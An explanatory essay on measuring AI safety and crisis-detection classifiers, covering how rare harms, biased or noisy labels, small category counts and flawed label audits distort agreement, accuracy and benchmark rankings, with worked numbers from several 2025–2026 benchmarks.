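OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or 5 in 10,000, contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Suppose raters flag 80% of these messages (their sensitivity) and pass 99% of the others (their specificity). In 10,000 messages, they will flag 4 of the 5 suicidal messages and about 100 of the other 9,995, so only 4 of their about 104 flags will be right.

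Better sensitivity would barely help, because even if the raters caught all five, only 5 of 105 flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would have to rise to about 99.96%.

Teams therefore select cases that are likely to be harmful, and test sets are often about half harmful. For example, *Safety-Flag*, a 2026 benchmark for content moderators, takes about 200 items from each of several older benchmarks, split roughly evenly between harmful and benign.

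Agreement measured on such a set doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. The table assumes that two raters have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently.

| | Half the messages suicidal | 0.05% suicidal |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 83% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Share of a rater's flags that are right | 99% | 4% |

Results on real traffic may be better than those in the right-hand column, because the safe messages in a selected set tend to be difficult ones. Raters who wrongly flag 1% of song lyrics and dark jokes probably flag far fewer than 1% of recipe requests. A developer can check this only by having people label a random sample of traffic too.

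A filter's measured false alarm rate can depend heavily on which safe messages it is tested on. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a crisis filter built by the health company Verily. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis, the filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of the safe ones (specificity 0.992). Two clinicians had labelled these messages with a kappa of 0.99, but the safe messages concerned matters such as appointments and insurance, and 91% of the crisis messages were explicit. On 794 messages from an Nvidia dataset, the filter wrongly flagged 14.1% of the safe ones (specificity 0.859), about 18 times the earlier rate. If 2% of messages were about a crisis, 72% of the filter's flags would be correct at the lower false alarm rate and about 12% at the higher one.

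In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by labelling 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day on Twitter. About 0.29% were hateful, and kappa was 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. No classifier they tested combined high precision (the share of flags that are right) with high recall (sensitivity), although classifiers had done well on curated benchmarks. Most false alarms were offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group.

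Training on a balanced set also distorts a classifier's scores. If half the training messages are suicidal, a score of 90% means a 90% chance that a message from that set is suicidal. In traffic where 0.05% of messages are suicidal, a message with the same score has only about a 0.45% chance of being suicidal, assuming the safe training messages were a random sample.

### Errors that move the boundary

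Randomly flipped labels move a classifier's probabilities towards 50% but not across it, as they do with a reward model's preferences. So with enough data, a classifier that flags messages that are more likely harmful than not will still flag the right ones. But if 15% of labels are flipped, its scores will range only from 15% to 85%, so a cautious developer who flags everything above 10% would flag every message.

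Label errors that are more common in one class than the other shift the classifier's decision boundary. If raters miss 40% of suicidal messages and never flag a safe one, a message that careful raters would flag with probability *p* is labeled harmful with probability 0.6*p*, which reaches 50% only when *p* is 83%. A classifier trained on these labels with a 50% threshold will therefore pass many messages that are probably suicidal. But it still ranks messages correctly, so a developer who knows the miss rate can correct the problem by lowering the threshold to 30%.

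Errors that depend on the text are harder to fix because they can change how a classifier ranks messages. Suppose raters flag only 40% of messages that hint at suicide, such as one about finding a new home for a dog, but flag 45% of dark jokes about exams. A classifier that learns these rates will score the jokes above the hints, so any threshold low enough to flag the hints will also flag the jokes. More labels from the same raters would make the classifier reproduce this wrong order more closely.

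Random label errors do little harm to classifiers. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small classifier on 127,465 examples after corrupting some of the labels at random. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.0 with the original labels and 80.6 with 30% of them corrupted. Training on a quarter of the examples, with no added errors, gave 81.4. These results are consistent with the formula for random flips, by which a set of labels with 30% flipped carries about as much information as a correctly labeled set one-sixth the size.

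*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, a 2022 paper that tested models on labelling the parts of speech in tweets, found that the models' robustness to random errors didn't extend to human errors, which are correlated with the text. Na's experiment therefore provides little evidence about a classifier trained on labels from clinicians who all overlook the same hints.

A classifier can also have a good F1 score but perform poorly at the settings developers need. When Na set the threshold so that the classifier flagged only 1% of safe items, it caught 45% of harmful ones. Even that rate would produce about 100 false flags for every 10,000 safe messages.

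### Fewer examples for each label

Splitting a rare category leaves even fewer test examples in each group, so each missed message lowers recall more. If a test set contains 60 suicidal messages, missing one lowers recall by 1.7 percentage points. If a developer splits them by type and timing and the smallest group has three messages, missing one of those lowers that group's recall by 33 points.

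*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) had a team of psychologists and a social worker label Reddit posts for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse and other crises. Over three practice rounds, the list grew from 6 labels to 15 as the team added child abuse, separated active suicidal thoughts (with intent, a method or preparation) from passive ones, and divided every crisis into ongoing and past. The final test set has 600 posts. The table gives the clinicians' kappa for five of the labels in the third practice round.

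| Label | Test posts | Clinicians' kappa | GPT-5's F1 | Claude Sonnet 4's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive suicidal thoughts, ongoing | 77 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Active suicidal thoughts, ongoing | 54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Active suicidal thoughts, past | 11 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Child abuse, ongoing | 9 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts, past | 4 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

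The large difference between the models in the last row comes from only four posts. GPT-5 found all four with one false alarm, and Claude found two with two false alarms. Macro F1, the average over all 15 labels, was 0.816 for GPT-5 and 0.775 for Claude, and nearly two-thirds of that gap comes from this label. Claude was ahead by two posts out of 600 on the share of posts labelled exactly right.

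The clinicians' near-zero kappas aren't dependable either, because each practice round had only 60 posts and many labels appeared once or twice. Average kappa fell from 0.71 in the first round to 0.63 in the third, while average AC1 rose from 0.86 to 0.96, as expected when labels become rarer. Byun and colleagues took the AC1 figures as a sign of strong reliability and had only one clinician label each post from then on. The test set therefore can't be used to estimate how often a second clinician would have chosen a different label.

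Some validation sets are smaller still. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, a 2026 paper on automated testing, checked a crisis detector on 40 posts, ten in each of four classes. A detector that catches 75% of a class overall would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. The detector's precision for "no crisis" was 0.77. Since it recognised all ten posts without a crisis, this means that it also put three crisis posts in that class. The paper wrongly interprets the figure as a tendency towards false alarms, which it calls a desirable bias.

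Discarding doubtful examples from training data can make the shortage worse. Byun and colleagues had three language models label about 4,200 training posts. They built one training set from the posts on which at least two models agreed, and a stricter set from those on which all three agreed. The stricter rule removed 12% of the "no crisis" labels but 55% of the child abuse labels. For the smallest model they trained, the stricter set raised the share of posts labelled exactly right from 73.3% to 75.0%, but lowered macro F1 from 66.3 to 64.8.

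The models could also agree with each other without sharing the clinicians' definition. On the test posts, their majority vote found 28 of the 31 cases of past child abuse but also applied the label to 21 other posts. Byun and colleagues attribute such errors to models treating any sexual incident involving a minor as child abuse, whereas the clinicians required an adult perpetrator. However, the definition in the models' prompt covers abuse "when victim is under 18" and doesn't mention the perpetrator's age. Some of the errors may therefore have come from correctly applying an incomplete definition, and a classifier trained on the models' labels would learn to make the same errors.

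### What wrong labels do to a test score

A perfect classifier tested on labels with 15% random error will score 85%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. The formula for flipped preferences also applies to yes-or-no test labels, so random errors shrink the differences between classifiers. At 15% error, classifiers with true accuracies of 94% and 90% score about 81% and 78%. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, a 2026 audit of safety benchmarks, finds the same shrinkage for random swaps and warns that errors related to a model's score could instead widen the difference.

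A classifier that shares the raters' bias can outscore a more accurate one. Suppose a test has 1,000 messages, and the raters wrongly marked 150 hints of suicide as safe. Classifier A is right about 98% of all messages, including the hints. Classifier B is right about 95% of the correctly labelled messages but repeats the raters' mistake on 120 of the 150 hints. Against these labels, A scores 83.6% and B scores 92.8%, although B's true accuracy is only about 84%. If an audit finds that 15% of test labels are wrong, a score well above 85% suggests that the classifier has learned the raters' mistakes.

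Accuracy is even less informative when the harm is rare. In the example of 10,000 messages, 104 were flagged and only 4 of those flags were right. A perfect classifier would disagree with 101 of the labels (100 wrong flags and one missed case), for an accuracy of 98.99%. A classifier that never flagged anything would disagree with 104, for an accuracy of 98.96%.

A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean very little. Even with perfect labels, chance alone could easily separate the scores of two equally accurate classifiers by up to 3 points if they gave different verdicts on 90 of 600 posts. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 chatbots responded to 718 simulated crises, then resampled the conversations to check whether each gap between models next to each other in the ranking held up. Only 11 of the 24 gaps did, so the paper groups the models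 into bands instead of ranking them individually.

Resampling can't detect a scoring method that consistently favours one kind of response. In *DistressBench*, longer replies tended to score higher, and adjusting for length moved the top model to seventh place. Rein and colleagues note that the adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or writing a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

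Relabelling an entire test set is expensive, but a developer comparing two classifiers needs to recheck only the posts that the two classify differently. When their results match, a wrong label raises or lowers both scores equally. Several clinicians could label the 90 posts where the results differ, without knowing which classifier gave which result.

### Audits of safety datasets

Label audits suggest that errors are common, but their results depend on which labels the auditors check. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a 2026 report, describes an open safety classifier whose developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors it made on public benchmarks. They judged the benchmark label wrong in 51.5% of these cases, including 77% of the harmful prompts the classifier had apparently missed but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. After correcting the labels, they lowered their estimate of the smaller version's miss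 rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

The examples make some of this believable. One benchmark, for instance, had marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. But HaloGuard's developers reviewed only the classifier's failures, so corrections could only raise its score. They would have missed any label that the classifier and the benchmark both got wrong. They also judged the prompts by their own written policy, so some "mislabels" may be correct under the benchmark's definition. And they corrected only HaloGuard's scores, which therefore can't be compared with the uncorrected scores of its rivals.

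*CRADLE Bench* has a milder form of this problem. A psychologist rechecked 131 test posts because the clinicians' labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This finds slips efficiently but misses any mistake that the clinicians and the models share. Rechecking a random sample of the other 469 posts would have shown how common shared mistakes were.

The Nvidia messages give a cleaner estimate because two clinicians reviewed all 794 for Nelson and colleagues. They changed 55 labels (6.9%), 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe. A classifier that agreed with the clinicians on every message would have scored only 93% on the original labels. One clinician worked for Verily, but because the two reviewed every message, they did not single out those that Verily's filter got wrong.

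### Predicting the broad category first

A classifier can be much better at recognising a crisis than at labelling it correctly. GPT-5 labelled 81.8% of *CRADLE Bench* posts exactly right, but its published precision and recall for "no crisis" imply that it correctly judged whether there was a crisis in about 94%. In roughly 75 of the 109 posts it got wrong, it recognised a crisis but chose the wrong type, timing or combination of labels.

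Verily's filter first decides whether a message describes a crisis, then assigns categories to those that do. The first stage made 16 errors in 1,800 messages (0.9%). Of the 898 messages it flagged, the second stage gave 88 (9.8%) at least one wrong category. If every category triggers the same crisis-line banner, those 88 errors do no harm.

Developers can therefore have the classifier predict the broad category and keep the narrow labels for analysing its failures. They can also train it on the narrow labels and add up the probabilities within each broad category. Suppose a classifier gives a message a 40% chance of showing active suicidal thoughts and a 35% chance of showing passive ones. Neither reaches a 50% threshold, but if the labels exclude each other, the chance that the message shows suicidal thoughts of either kind is 75%.

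HaloGuard's developers used narrow categories to vary the training data. They wrote 2,940 subcategories and generated harmful prompts for each, along with harmless prompts on the same topic. The classifier itself returns only a verdict and a much broader category. It scored well on benchmarks, but the report doesn't show how much the subcategories contributed.

Labelling in stages carries early mistakes into later stages. For *GLiGuard*, another 2026 safety classifier, a language model assigned narrow harm categories only to items that people had already labelled unsafe, and everything labelled safe automatically became "benign". A harmful message that the raters missed would have both the wrong safety label and the wrong category.

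### Thresholds and human review

Missing a case does more harm in some categories than in others, so each category can have its own threshold. If missing a suicidal message is 20 times as bad as showing a needless banner, the classifier should show the banner whenever the probability that a message is suicidal exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The threshold should be far higher for an action that could frighten or expose someone, such as contacting the police. HaloGuard uses a separate threshold for every label it predicts. Setting each threshold requires enough examples, and nine posts about ongoing child abuse are too few.

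People can review uncertain cases. If a second rater with the same error rates read the 104 flagged messages from the first example, they would keep the flags on about three of the four suicidal messages and one of the 100 false alarms, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if both raters mistook the same dark jokes for suicidal messages.

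Human review also suits classifiers that rank messages well but can't be trusted to decide alone. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of classifier scores, so reviewers who read the 320 highest-scoring tweets out of 10,000 would find about 14 of the 29 hateful ones. The number of reviewers then limits how much harm such review can prevent. In a simulation with the staffing that Twitter had reported, it prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets.

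Developers should also report separate test scores for clear and contested cases. If three clinicians label each message, one score can cover the messages on which all three agreed and another the messages on which they split two to one. On a split message, a clinician picked at random from the three matches the majority two-thirds of the time. A classifier that scores 70% on split messages is therefore doing about as well as a clinician, but the same score on unanimous messages would be a serious failure.

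### When narrow categories are worth having

Narrow categories are useful when different harms need different responses. Byun and colleagues separated ongoing from past crises because someone in current danger needs immediate help. Some labels, such as child abuse, may also carry a legal duty to report. Lee and colleagues argue that broad categories also make it hard to see why a chatbot fails. Their taxonomy combines seven kinds of harm with four roles a chatbot can play in each, giving 28 behaviours, so starting a harmful exchange and going along with one are labelled separately.

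Narrow categories can also expose failures that an average hides. One model in *DistressBench* returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations overall, but in 34.2% of those where the user was becoming more agitated and only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide. A developer who saw only the overall rate might have concluded that the filter was too cautious about suicide.

But raters have to be able to apply the extra detail. In *DistressBench*, clinicians who judged whether a chatbot's final reply met specific criteria had a kappa of 0.64. When they labelled the same conversations turn by turn, kappa was about 0.03, and Rein and colleagues withdrew the analysis that depended on those labels. The split between active and passive suicidal thoughts in *CRADLE Bench* is more promising. For ongoing cases, the clinicians' kappas were 1.00 and 0.92, and each label had dozens of test posts.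 The split is also useful because a user who has already bought pills needs a different response from one who wishes they could disappear.
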